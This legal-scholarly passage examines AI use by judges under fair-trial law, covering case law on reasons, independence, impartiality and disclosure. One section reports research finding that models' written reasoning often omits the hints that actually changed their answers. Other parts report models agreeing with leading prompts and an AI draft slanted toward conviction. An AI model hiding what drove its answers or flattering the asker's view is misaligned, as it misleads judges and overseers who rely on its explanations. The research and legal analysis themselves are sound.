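Existing case law offers the Court two remedies. It can apply *Cerovšek*, under which even complete reasons are inadequate if they did not come from the person who decided the case. Alternatively, it can apply the *Terra Woningen* test of whether the domestic court really examined the decisive facts. Both require evidence from outside the judgment.

### Borrowed reasons and missing ones

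Courts may sometimes adopt reasons that someone else wrote. In *García Ruiz v. Spain* (1999), a man suing for unpaid fees complained that the appeal court had added almost nothing to the judgment against him. The Strasbourg Court accepted that a court dismissing an appeal may in principle simply endorse the lower court's reasons. But it had already held in *Helle v. Finland* (1997) that the higher court must in fact address the essential issues and may not endorse the earlier findings "without further ado".

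*García Ruiz* would be a weak precedent for a government defending a judge who signed a model's draft. The Spanish appeal court adopted the reasons of a judge who had heard the parties, after the loser had read and attacked them. The parties usually see a model's draft only when it has become the judgment. *García Ruiz* also makes the first instance more important, because if a trial judge signs a model's reasons and the appeal court endorses them in a sentence, the case may pass through two courts without any judge having worked out the grounds.

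In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), Canada's Supreme Court held that copying alone does not invalidate a judgment. The trial judge had taken 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the claimants' written submissions. The Court presumed that he had done his job unless the other side showed that a reasonable person would conclude he had not put his mind to the issues. He had rejected some of the claimants' arguments, which indicated that he had considered the issues. The same test would suit AI drafts fairly well, because it depends on how the judge used the text, whoever wrote it. But the hospital's lawyers had been able to answer the submissions before the judge copied them. A chatbot's contribution is closer to a brief the parties have not seen, and that was the Strasbourg Court's concern about the foreign minister's opinion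 in *Chevrol*.

Juries in several European countries give no reasons for their verdicts, and the Convention allows this. A state might argue that the Convention should treat an opaque AI system the same way. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the Grand Chamber held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Taxquet, convicted of murdering a politician, could not understand his, because the jury had answered four brief questions about him that were worded the same as those about his co-accused. According to a dissent in the later Lhermitte case, republished by Lexploria, the safeguards that can make up for a lack of reasons include the presiding judge's directions on the law and the evidence, and precise, unequivocal questions.

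*Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016) was a harder case. Geneviève Lhermitte had killed her five children, and her lawyers argued that a mental disturbance had left her unable to control her actions. The psychiatric experts came to agree during the trial, but the jury convicted her. By ten votes to seven, the Grand Chamber found that she could still understand why she was convicted, partly from a later sentencing judgment that referred to her determination and cold-bloodedness. The professional judges who wrote that judgment had been absent when the jury discussed her guilt, but they had deliberated on the sentence with the jurors and so could learn the jurors' thinking in a way the two Slovenian judges could not.

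The Inter-American Court extended the protection to victims in *V.R.P., V.P.C. and Others v. Nicaragua* (2018). A jury had acquitted a father accused of raping his nine-year-old daughter. The Court accepted that a jury has reasons even if it does not state them, and that a verdict without stated reasons is compatible with the American Convention. But it required that someone who knows the evidence and the debate at trial be able to reconstruct the logic of the decision. The Court found a violation because the Nicaraguan procedure had not offered enough protection against an arbitrary verdict.

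I doubt that an unexplained AI verdict could shelter behind these cases.

The Strasbourg Court accommodates juries out of respect for an old institution in which citizens hear the evidence in person, a reason that does not apply to a new AI system. A state could copy the safeguards used with juries by having the software answer narrow statutory questions. The answers might explain a decision on whether a tenant paid the rent, but not one on whether a mother could control her actions.

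### Precedents that do not exist

A party can use the duty to give reasons to challenge an invented precedent in Strasbourg, where it would otherwise count only as a mistake of national law. If the only authority for a decisive point does not exist, the court has only appeared to give a reason. The losing party is also worse off than if the court had given no reason, because lawyers with a short deadline must spend part of it looking for a case that does not exist.

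In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in the US state of Georgia had signed an order that refused to reopen a divorce and relied on two non-existent cases. The husband's lawyer had drafted the order, as lawyers there often do for the winning side. The Georgia Court of Appeals suspected that generative AI had produced the false citations. It set the order aside and sent the case back because the citations had prevented it from reviewing the decision properly. It also fined the lawyer $2,500.

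The best Strasbourg authority for an applicant whose national courts left such a ruling in place is *Bochan v. Ukraine (no. 2)* (2015). Maria Bochan had won an earlier case in Strasbourg over unfair proceedings about a house, and she asked Ukraine's Supreme Court to reopen the domestic case. That court refused, falsely stating that the Strasbourg court had found the Ukrainian decisions lawful and criticised only the delay. The Grand Chamber ruled that this gross distortion of the earlier judgment was arbitrary and amounted to a denial of justice, in violation of Article 6.

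Two years later, in *Moreira Ferreira (no. 2)*, the Grand Chamber refused to extend this to a merely debatable reading of its judgment. It explained that reasons breach Article 6 when they rest on a manifest error of fact or law that results in a denial of justice. A ruling that depends on a fictitious case could meet that test, since no court could reasonably hold that the case exists, but a ruling that cites three real authorities and one fictitious one almost certainly would not. The applicant would still have to show that the fictitious case mattered to the result, and that a higher court had the chance to correct the error and did not.

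### Whether a model's reasons are its own

If a judge decides a case and then has a model write the reasons, the text should be compared with what persuaded the judge. If the model decides, or proposes the outcome that the judge adopts, the text should be compared with whatever produced the model's answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the two match.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. Claude's explanations that omitted the hint were on average longer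 than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Ordinary questions produce the same problem less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another and, separately, whether the second was larger than the first. Some models answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate ranged from 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. Better models contradicted themselves much less, which is encouraging. But the test detects only unfaithfulness that produces a contradiction, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the model that usually did not mention the hints.

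Researchers can compare a model's explanation with its computation more directly by looking inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

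All of these models are now old, and multiple-choice questions with hints are very different from a trial. The findings still matter because the Strasbourg Court said in *Cerovšek* that one purpose of reasons is to let others detect bias. If a police officer's comment in the file makes a model lean towards the prosecution, but its written reasons discuss only the admissible evidence, the defence will look for the bias in the wrong place.

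Human judges' written reasons do not reliably reflect what influenced their decisions either. The defendant's character influenced the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes experiment, but their written reasons discussed precedent and policy instead. The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that how a judge reaches a result is separate from how the judge justifies it, and that the justification is what should matter in law. If he is right, a model's hidden process does not matter, provided that the grounds it gives are sound.

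Neither court has gone that far. In the Slovenian case, the appeal court found the written reasons clear and reasonable, but the Strasbourg Court rejected them because they were not the reasons that had persuaded Judge A.K. The Inter-American Court describes reasons as the outward expression of a justification, which likewise assumes that the justification came first. A government defending an AI judge would have to show that the published grounds had determined the result, for instance by changing one ground at a time and checking whether the outcome changed. Nobody can run that test on a human judge, so if a system passed it, there would be better evidence that its stated reasons were the real ones than there is for any court now.

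## Independence and impartiality: who controls the tool, and bias in the judge or the model

A judge can give full and honest reasons for a decision and still fail to be independent or impartial. Independence means nobody can dictate the decision or pressure the judge into it. Impartiality means the judge has no stake in the case and has not decided it in advance. AI affects independence because somebody other than the judge chooses, configures and updates the model. It affects impartiality because a model's answers can favour one kind of litigant even if no person in the courtroom does.

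### Pressure from outside the court and from inside it

To decide whether a tribunal is independent, the European Court of Human Rights considers how the state appoints the tribunal's members, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the tribunal appears independent. In *Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia* (2009), the Court held that judges must also have internal independence, meaning freedom from pressure by fellow judges and by those who run their court, such as its president.

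An insurance company had sued the applicant, and the president of the court that heard her appeal had earlier filed a criminal complaint against her over the same events. He did not sit in her case, but the Strasbourg Court examined whether his powers under Croatian law could create "latent pressures" that made the judges who did sit reluctant to contradict him. He had to assign cases in a fixed order and could lose his post if he broke the rules. He could appraise judges and start disciplinary proceedings, but a judge could appeal against a bad appraisal, and a separate council decided on discipline. By five votes to two, the Court found the judges sufficiently independent of him.

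The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Tadić v. Croatia*, about a man convicted of conspiring to buy a Supreme Court decision. According to its *Judgment concerning Croatia* (2023), the Supreme Court's president had been involved in the trial but had very little real influence over the other judges.

*Parlov-Tkalčić* helps an applicant who cannot prove that anyone put pressure on the judge, because the Court examined what the president's powers could cause. But the Court also conceded that every way of supervising judges carries some risk, so an applicant would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, not just that influence was possible.

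The Inter-American Court protects the independence of the judiciary as an institution and of each judge individually. In *Reverón Trujillo v. Venezuela* (2009), a provisional judge had got her dismissal annulled but had not got her job back. The Court listed a proper appointment process, security of tenure and protection from external pressure as guarantees of independence, and held that provisional judges need them too. A judge whom the administration can easily dismiss will find it harder to reject an AI recommendation that the administration endorses, so a tool that is harmless in a court of permanent judges could threaten independence in a court of provisional ones.

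### Who controls the model

Courts have always relied on the state for buildings, computers and databases, and paying for these does not give a ministry control over judgments. But whoever controls a model's settings can affect the content of its answers. The operator can add standing instructions to every question a judge asks, decide which judgments the model retrieves, and replace the model with a new version overnight. A ministry could use these powers to make answers about benefit claims slightly stricter, and a judge who asks one question at a time would be unlikely to notice.

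A ministry that runs the system is in the most delicate position, because the state is a party to every criminal case and to many other disputes. After *Belilos*, an ordinary citizen's reasonable suspicion matters even if no official has touched the settings. The government's best reply would be that judges may ignore the tool, whereas the Dutch minister in *Van de Hurk* could set a judgment aside. That reply would be much stronger with safeguards like the Croatian ones. Judges would choose the model, a public record would list every change to it, and nobody with power over judges' careers could see what an individual judge had asked.

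The rule about who can see judges' questions is easy to overlook. Researchers in Pakistan used JudgeGPT's chat logs to study what judges delegated to it. A court president with the same logs would know which judges used the tool and for what.

Productivity rules can also put pressure on judges to use AI without mentioning it. The Croatian legislation in *Parlov-Tkalčić* allowed disciplinary proceedings against a judge who, without good reason, decided fewer cases in a year than the national average. If most judges adopt a drafting tool and speed up, the average rises, and a judge who prefers to work unaided may fall below it. Stolper (2026) similarly warns in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6* that judges may feel bound to follow a tool's recommendations if their institution encourages them to use it.

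When a judge uses a public chatbot, a private company controls the settings. The company has no say in the judge's career, so the pressure that concerned the Court in *Parlov-Tkalčić* is mostly absent. But it can change the model at any time for its own reasons, without telling the judge or the parties. The problem is more serious if the company is a party to the case. A judge who asked a chatbot to assess a claim against its maker would be taking advice from the defendant's product, and the claimant would have good reason for doubt even without proof that the company had steered the answer.

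### Software that checks draft judgments

Courts have good reason to want a tool that compares draft judgments with earlier ones, since people with the same dispute should get the same answer. In *Hann-Invest* (2024), a Croatian case, the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, examined a similar check carried out by people.

At Croatia's commercial appeal court, a judgment could go to the parties only after a "registrations judge" had recorded it. In three cases connected with insolvency, panels of three judges had decided unanimously and signed their judgments. The registrations judge sent the judgments back because he disagreed. One of the panels deliberated again and kept its decision, so he referred the issue to a meeting of the judges in that section of the court. They adopted a "legal position" that matched his view and bound the panel.

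The Court of Justice ruled that EU law forbids both forms of intervention, because only the panel responsible for a case may decide it. The registrations judge could influence the result although he had taken no part in the proceedings. No legislation appeared to give him that power, and no clear criteria limited it. In one case he had favoured one of two conflicting lines of case law, and in another he had cited no earlier decision. The parties did not know about the section meeting and could not put their arguments to it. Sanz-Caballero (2025) traces how the Court's reasoning differed from that of the Advocate General, who advises it.

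If software held back a judgment until the panel brought it into line with earlier cases, the result should be the same. A program might apply clearer criteria than the registrations judge did, but the approval would still come from outside the panel. However, the Court of Justice accepts that an outside judge may refer a case to a larger panel if the first panel has not yet deliberated, the legislation clearly states when this may happen, and the parties can take part. A program that pointed out a conflicting precedent before the panel deliberated would interfere even less.

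It is harder to say what should happen if the court's administration instructs a research model to treat one of two conflicting lines of case law as correct. Judges could still disagree with the model's answer, so the instruction would lack the binding force of the Croatian section's position. But the parties could not argue against an instruction they did not know about, and the judges might not know about it either. *Hann-Invest* requires protection against indirect influence as well as orders. A government could reply that courts have long circulated handbooks with the administration's view of the law, but a lawyer can read a handbook and tell the judge why it is wrong.

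*Hann-Invest* interprets the EU treaty's guarantee of effective judicial protection, so it does not bind the Strasbourg Court or Council of Europe states outside the EU. But it relies on *Parlov-Tkalčić* for the rule on internal independence, and the Strasbourg Court would probably find *Hann-Invest* persuasive.

### Two tests of impartiality

The Strasbourg Court has distinguished two tests of impartiality since *Piersack v. Belgium* (1982). Under the subjective test, it asks whether the judge was actually prejudiced, and presumes impartiality until someone proves otherwise. Under the objective test, it asks whether there were enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt. The applicant's suspicion is relevant but not decisive, because an outsider must also be able to see the reason for it.

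Most cases are decided on the objective test, since evidence of what a judge privately thinks is rare. Piersack's presiding judge had earlier headed the section of the prosecution service that handled his case, and that was enough for a violation whatever the judge had personally done there. In *Hauschildt v. Denmark* (1989), a judge had repeatedly kept the accused in custody because of a "particularly confirmed suspicion" of guilt. Pre-trial decisions do not normally disqualify a judge, but deciding whether such a suspicion existed was too close to deciding guilt at trial. In *Micallef v. Malta* (2009), the presiding appeal judge was the brother of the other side's lawyer.

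The Inter-American Court applies similar standards. In *Palamara Iribarne v. Chile* (2005), where military courts had prosecuted a former naval officer over a book he wrote, it required judges to approach the facts without prejudice and to offer objective guarantees that exclude doubt about their impartiality.

The objective test is strict about connections. In *Mlinarević v. Croatia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2026), a constitutional judge's son was a trainee at the law firm that represented a co-defendant. The son could not have represented anyone in the case, and all six judges on the panel had agreed on the result. The Strasbourg Court still unanimously found a violation, because the son depended on the firm for his job and references, and his father had neither told the president of his court nor withdrawn.

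A judge can also lose the appearance of impartiality by stating a conclusion too early. In *Gorše v. Slovenia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025), the applicant had been the liquidator of an insolvent company. Before his trial, two co-defendants pleaded guilty to helping him. The judge who accepted their pleas described the applicant's conduct in detail and named him as a "perpetrator", without saying that no court had yet established his guilt. The same judge then presided over the panel that convicted him.

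The Strasbourg Court accepted that the judge bore the applicant no personal prejudice. The trial had been thorough, with thirty-eight witnesses and a 143-page judgment. The Court nevertheless found violations of the right to an impartial tribunal and the presumption of innocence, because the earlier judgments had given the applicant a legitimate reason to fear that the judge had already formed a view. Under the Court's case law, the fact that a judge has previously tried a co-accused is not enough to establish a violation. The problem here was the wording of the earlier judgments, and a few careful sentences might have avoided it.

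Under *Gorše*, a judge does not become partial just by reading a text that calls the accused guilty, as every indictment does. If a judge asks a model to predict the verdict before trial, the prediction is an outside opinion until the judge adopts it, as the judge in *Gorše* had adopted his own earlier description. But a judge can adopt a prediction early and without saying so, as a Colombian case shows.

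### A conviction drafted before the closing arguments

*STP21973-2025* (2025), a ruling by the Sala de Decisión de Tutelas N.º 2 of Colombia's Supreme Court, concerns a man on trial in Cali for sexual offences against a child under fourteen. The judge had heard the evidence and scheduled the closing arguments and the announcement of the verdict for 19 September 2025. While preparing those arguments, the defence found a document with the judge's signature in the digital case file, sentencing the man to eighteen years in prison.

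The defence asked the judge to withdraw. She refused, and a second judge agreed with her. She explained that a court employee had uploaded the draft by mistake, and that it was meant only for adding the parties' closing arguments. The two judges reasoned that she had neither reviewed nor changed the draft, that it contained no assessment of evidence, and that only the defence had seen it. They also held that an earlier opinion disqualifies a judge only if it binds the judge. The accused brought a *tutela* and lost in Cali's higher court.

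On 2 December 2025 the chamber reversed that decision. The document transcribed testimony from this trial, assessed the evidence and found guilt proved beyond all doubt "in the court's judgment", so it was not a generic template. It also described the closing arguments and the announcement of the verdict as if they had already taken place.

The chamber found a violation because of this premature conviction. It held that acquittal and conviction must remain equally possible until a court announces its verdict, and that the draft had turned the closing arguments into a ritual. This breached the presumption of innocence. It also breached objective impartiality, because a reasonable observer would doubt that the court could still decide freely. The chamber inferred from the draft's content and signature that the judge had formed her view early, which bears on subjective impartiality too. The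 accidental upload did not matter, since the irregularity was reaching conclusions on the merits before hearing the parties.

The chamber dealt with AI separately, at the end of the ruling. After the transcript of the victim's testimony, the draft contained a passage that thanked the user for sharing the testimony and introduced an analysis of its usefulness for a conviction, covering the witness's credibility, the elements of the offence, corroboration and the standard of proof. The passage ended by offering to write the evidential assessment for the judgment. The chamber inferred from the language and structure that a generative AI tool had apparently produced it.

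The chamber found it most surprising that the analysis was expressly aimed at a conviction, which went far beyond the permitted uses of AI in Colombian courts. National guidelines forbid AI to take over assessing evidence or deciding the case. The chamber added that transferring responsibility to an AI system could even compromise the guarantee of the natural judge. But it did not know whether the analysis would have appeared in the final judgment, and it found no separate violation on this ground. It only urged the court to follow the guidelines if it used AI again.

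STP21973-2025 is therefore weak authority for the claim that using AI to assess testimony makes a trial unfair. The AI analysis was one of the features that showed the draft was a conviction, but the result would almost certainly have been the same if the employee had written every word unaided. If the court had produced the same AI analysis after the closing arguments, most of the reasoning behind the violation would not apply, and the accused would have needed a different argument, such as that the court had delegated its decision.

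The passage is still valuable evidence about impartiality, whoever typed the request. Normally nobody can see what a judge or clerk hoped to find in a transcript, but this analysis included its purpose, which was to reach a conviction.

The chamber moved the case to another judge without annulling the trial. It acknowledged that this judge would not have seen the witnesses, but held that impartiality and the presumption of innocence had to take priority over immediacy. After *Cutean*, a court in Europe could not safely copy the Colombian remedy unless the new judge heard the important witnesses again, and testifying again is a heavy burden on a child.

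### Measuring bias in a model

In the Colombian case, the request may have pushed the model towards a conviction. A model can also give biased answers to a neutral request. Its training texts include past court judgments and any prejudice that influenced them. Stolper adds that the people who label examples or grade a model's answers can pass on their own views to it.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this in sentencing. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and created 177,100 versions of the facts, changing one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, or whether the trial was public. They left out cases in which the detail could legitimately matter, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They then had sixteen models propose prison sentences and tested whether the changed detail shifted the sentences in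 a consistent direction.

Hu and colleagues found bias across the models, most strongly for demographic details. Newer and larger models were not significantly fairer. Models whose sentences were closer to those of real judges were more biased, perhaps because they had learned some of the judges' biases along with their sentencing scale. A challenge would also need to show how large the effect is, because a statistically reliable difference can be small.

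*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) compared older OpenAI models on tasks outside the courtroom and found that demographic details affected their decisions but not their summaries. That would support letting courts use models for summaries while keeping decisions for judges. The evidence from legal work is less reassuring. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested thirteen models on tasks that Korean judges might give them, including summarising judgments and analysing evidence. It tested for demographic bias with pairs of documents that differ only in a protected characteristic, such as gender.

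On these questions the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.845 out of 1, and the weakest scored 0.357. Evidence analysis was one of the easier tasks, but demographic bias was still common in it. Among the four strongest models, changing the gender caused the most problems. The scores overstate the bias because a model that misunderstands a case also loses points. They are based on only 28 source items.

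*TriBench-Ko* also tested leading prompts, which suggested a position, for example by favouring a lower court's decision that a higher court had rejected. The models scored 0.645 on average. GPT-5.4 scored 0.830, compared with 0.933 on questions that tested whether it would accept invented material. A broader experiment, *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), found the same tendency in six models. On moral questions, matters of preference and open debates, they agreed with a position more often when the wording favoured it.

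The tendency is harder to notice in legal work. In the simulated consultations of *DLawBench* (2026), models started from the client's version of events and used genuine legal knowledge to support it. A judge who pastes in the prosecution's summary could get a one-sided analysis without asking for one.

A model's tendency to reflect the judge's own view may matter more for impartiality than demographic bias. A judge who suspects that a witness is lying and asks the model for weaknesses in the testimony will get a list of them. The judge may take the list for independent confirmation, although it mostly restates the judge's suspicion in legal language, whereas a colleague might have disagreed. Asking the model for the opposite case as well would help, but a judge who has already decided has little reason to do so.

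### Human judges are biased too

Defenders of AI in courts can point out that human judges have all of these faults, and cite Spamann and Klöhn's experiment with federal judges. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, accepts that judges are prone to stereotypes and errors of reasoning at every stage of a case. But she denies that human and AI bias are equivalent, because in her view errors in AI systems are harder to detect and can multiply the harm. She also draws on social psychologists' findings that people accept a decision more readily if they could state their case and the authority seemed trustworthy, respectful and neutral. She argues that AI can damage this sense of fairness in ways that human judging does not.

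The argument from scale is strong, and it resembles Wolff's objection to one system deciding every case. If every judge in a country consults the same model, its bias also affects the appeal court that might have corrected a single prejudiced judge.

Lopes's point about detection is only partly right. An individual litigant can rarely show that a model was biased, as Stolper also notes. But researchers can detect a model's bias more easily than a judge's, with tests like those of Hu and colleagues. The law can even prevent researchers from measuring judges' bias. Stolper describes a French project that used machine learning to find patterns in the asylum decisions of individual judges, some of whom had rejected most applications. France responded by making it a crime to analyse or predict the behaviour of individual judges.

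The argument from perceived fairness has less legal weight than it may seem, because the objective test requires a justified fear, and surveys of litigants' feelings cannot show that a fear is justified. Comparing a model with human judges would not answer an applicant's complaint either, but the comparison matters to a government because judges' own biases remain if a court stops using the model.

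### Can a party object to a biased model?

The subjective test offers little help when no person is biased, because it concerns a judge's personal convictions, and a model is not a judge and has no convictions that an applicant could prove. Stolper suggests that a biased recommendation could affect the subjective element if the judge writes it into the judgment. But a judge who did so in good faith would still be presumed impartial.

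The objective test is more promising because it depends on facts that could raise doubts about impartiality, not on anyone's state of mind. The Court takes a tribunal's internal organisation into account, so a court's decision to give its judges a tool with a known bias is such a fact. However, most successful complaints have involved a judge's connections or earlier role in the case, so an applicant would be asking the Court to extend the test. General findings about language models would not be enough. The applicant would need to show that the judge had used the tool on a point that mattered, and that tests had found bias in that version, on that kind of task, against people like the applicant.

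Even then, the state would answer that the judge made the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed sentencing judges to see a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial system that critics accuse of racial bias. The court stressed that the score was only advisory. Stolper replies that making the final decision does not by itself guarantee impartiality, and research on automation bias supports her. A judge who knew of the measured bias and explained why it had not affected the finding would be in a far better position than one who had never asked whether the system was biased.

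A litigant may do better with a complaint of discrimination. Article 14 of the European Convention forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of the other Convention rights, including the right to a fair trial. In *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2007), the Grand Chamber considered tests that had placed a disproportionate number of Roma children in special schools. It accepted reliable statistics as initial evidence of indirect discrimination and did not require proof of intent. The Inter-American Court also recognised indirect discrimination in *Artavia Murillo et al. v. Costa Rica* (2012).

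A defendant relying on *D.H.* would need figures on the sentences that courts imposed when using the tool, because a laboratory test shows only what the model recommends. If those figures showed longer sentences for one ethnic group in comparable cases, the state would have to justify the difference. Neither the judges' good faith nor the model's lack of intentions would justify it.

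## What the parties must be told, and how delegation can be proved

A litigant can object to a biased model only after finding out that the judge used one, and most never find out. A paragraph pasted from a model's output looks like any other, and judges do not normally list the tools they used. The Strasbourg Court's case law on the right to comment requires courts to show the parties some of what reaches the judge. National rules on the secrecy of deliberation keep much of the rest from them, including evidence that could show whether the judge delegated the decision to the model.

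### Evidence the court found for itself

In 1945 Czechoslovakia nationalised margarine producers with more than 150 employees. After the fall of communism, seven heirs to a nationalised margarine company asked for it back. The restitution law covered only property that the state had taken after 25 February 1948, so they argued that the company had been too small for the 1945 decree to apply. The former owners had reported an average of 117.3 workers in margarine production. The Constitutional Court asked three archives and two ministries for more documents, and those it received included a trade union council's count of 204.3. The court relied on these documents to rule against the heirs, who had never seen them.

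In *Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a breach of Article 6. The Constitutional Court was free to gather evidence, but the parties had to be able to comment on everything submitted "with a view to influencing the court's decision". The government had argued that the judges mentioned the figure of 204 at the hearing and that the heirs' lawyer added nothing. This made little difference, because even reading the documents aloud would not have been enough. A party needs time to check what a document contains and whether it is authentic.

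The heirs' opponent had not seen the documents either, so the violation did not depend on one side having an advantage. This matters for AI because a chatbot's reply that only the judge has read leaves both parties equally uninformed. The heirs also did not have to show that they would have won, and the Court declined to speculate about it. They had claimed more than three billion korunas, and the Court awarded each of them 1.35 million, partly for the loss of a real opportunity.

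The Court still applies the rule, often to the same country. It found violations in *Janáček v. the Czech Republic* (2023), where the Constitutional Court had not passed on the lower courts' written observations, and in *Černý and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2025). The rule also covers some points of law. In *Clinique des Acacias and Others v. France* (2005), the Court required judges to hear the parties before deciding a case on a ground that nobody had raised. A judge who finds such a ground in a model's reply must therefore let the parties respond to it, but need not consult them about every precedent in the reply on a point they have already argued.

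This rule has exceptions. In *Krčmář* the Court noted that Czech law required no proof of generally known facts, of facts that judges know from their work, or of published legislation. In *Holub v. the Czech Republic* (2010) it rejected a complaint about undisclosed observations that contained nothing new, because the applicant had suffered no significant disadvantage. In *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017) it accepted that national courts could rely on a classified document that the applicant never saw, largely because the judges themselves had full access to it. A court would struggle to find a comparable reason for withholding a chatbot's reply from the parties.

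The Inter-American Court has protected access to the file mainly through the rights of the accused. In *Barreto Leiva v. Venezuela* (2009), it found a violation where the authorities had kept the investigation file from the defence.

### Experts, sifted files and data nobody could test

Showing the parties a document before judgment is sometimes too late. Mario and Andrée Mantovanelli's daughter died of hepatitis in 1982, after eleven general anaesthetics, all including the drug halothane, during treatment for an infected thumb. Her parents sued the hospital. The French court appointed a medical expert, who interviewed five of the hospital's staff, including the surgeon and the anaesthetist. French law required him to tell the parents when the interviews would take place, but he didn't. They did receive his report, more than three years before the hearing.

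The European Court of Human Rights found a violation in *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), by five votes to four. The expert had answered the question the court had to decide, in a field the judges did not know. His report did not bind them, but it was likely to have "a preponderant influence" on their view of the facts, so the parents needed a say before he finished it. The dissenters thought three years had given the parents ample time to challenge the report, with their own doctor if necessary.

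A judge who asks a model whether an anaesthetist was negligent does much the same as the French court, but less formally. A party can answer a model's reply more easily than an expert's report, though. The parents could not repeat the expert's interviews, whereas a litigant who knows the judge's question can put it to the same model within minutes and add the facts the judge left out. In most cases, it would probably be enough for the judge to show the parties the question and the reply before deciding.

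A model can also influence a judge by what it omits from a summary. In *Sigurður Einarsson*, the Icelandic bank case, investigators held an estimated 20 million emails and put some 6,300 pages before the trial court, according to the government's submissions to the European Court of Human Rights. The Court accepted that prosecutors have to sift so much data, but it called a defence role in setting the criteria of relevance an important safeguard. A party could ask for a similar role when a judge has a model condense a large file, but the analogy is not close. The defence could not search the data that the prosecutors had sifted, whereas parties normally have the whole court file. They would therefore do better to name the documents that matter and ask the judge to address them. If the judgment then ignores a decisive one, they can complain about its reasons.

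*Yalçınkaya* concerned material that the defence could not test at all. Turkish courts had convicted a former teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, relying decisively on his use of the messaging application ByLock. The intelligence service had obtained the ByLock data from the application's server. The teacher received the authorities' reports based on the data, but not the data itself.

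The European Court of Human Rights accepted that there may have been good reasons for withholding the data. But the Turkish courts never told the applicant those reasons and did not respond when he asked for an independent examination. The appeal court requested the content of his messages but gave judgment without waiting for it. The Court held that when the defence cannot test evidence at first hand, national courts must subject its reliability to "the most searching scrutiny". The vote on Article 6 was sixteen to one, according to the press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). In 2025 the Court reached the same conclusion for 239 more people, as Courthouse News reported in *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025).

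*Yalçınkaya* would apply directly if prosecutors relied on the output of an AI system, such as a facial comparison. It applies less directly to a judge's own query, which nobody presents as evidence. But a party who wants to test the system's reply to the judge needs to know the model, the version and the question. After some months, the company may have withdrawn that version. A court that could not supply these details would have to confirm from another source any fact it took from the reply, and could then cite that source instead.

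### The life of a solar panel

In June 2024 a judge of the Gelderland District Court in the Netherlands decided a dispute between neighbours, one of whom had reduced the output of the other's solar panels by raising his roof. To calculate the loss, the judge needed to know how long panels from 2009 last and what electricity costs. The judgment states that the judge estimated both partly with the help of ChatGPT. The judge put the lifetime at 25 to 30 years, used the midpoint of 27.5, and put the price at 0.30 euros per kilowatt-hour.

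The figures were plausible, but they affected the award. Panels installed in 2009 would last until 2034 at one end of the range and 2039 at the other, and each extra year adds to the loss. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the parties had a chance to comment on the estimate. A government would answer that Dutch law, like Czech law, lets judges use generally known facts without proof. That is a fair answer for the price of electricity, which anyone could look up, but a weaker one for the panels, because their life depends on the make and the owner might have had a manufacturer's guarantee.

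The judge could have avoided the problem by sending both sides the estimate and giving them two weeks to object. I doubt a complaint would succeed in Strasbourg, though. The sum was small, and after *Holub* the Court could well reject the application without examining whether the judge should have asked the parties.

### A judge who declared it

*VP Evans v. HMRC* (2025), a decision of the United Kingdom's First-tier Tribunal, is an example of voluntary disclosure. The taxpayers asked the tribunal to make the tax authority, HMRC, hand over documents. Judge Christopher McNall decided the application without a hearing and stated in his decision that he had used AI to produce it. Microsoft's Copilot Chat had summarised the documents in the case, and he had treated the summaries as a first draft and checked them. He said he had not used it for legal research and had weighed the arguments entirely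 himself. He explained that the application suited this method because he heard no witnesses and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest.

Official guidance in England and Wales does not generally require judges to describe their preparatory work, so the judge could have left the summaries unmentioned. The parties learned of them only from the decision, when it was too late to comment. But the summaries covered documents the parties already had and, if accurate, added no new facts to the case, so *Krčmář* gives the parties little ground for complaint.

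The statement does not prove that he checked anything, but it commits him to a specific account, and he would face serious consequences if that account turned out to be false. A judge who knows that the decision must include such a statement also has a reason to do the checking. In the Dutch case, by contrast, disclosure in the judgment did not replace asking the parties, because ChatGPT had supplied a fact.

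### A leftover line in Esquel

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. The case relied heavily on footage from neighbours' security cameras. A police officer had recognised the man in it, and a forensic expert had concluded that the person in the images closely resembled him. The defence objected that it had seen no record of how the police copied the footage, and that the expert had dated his report five days after the day set for his examination. The judge rejected both objections in Part IV of the judgment.

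A line just above Part IV reads, in translation, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The defence had not complained about it, but the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, the criminal appeal chamber, noticed it while examining how the judge had answered the objections. On 15 October 2025 the chamber unanimously annulled the conviction of its own motion and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

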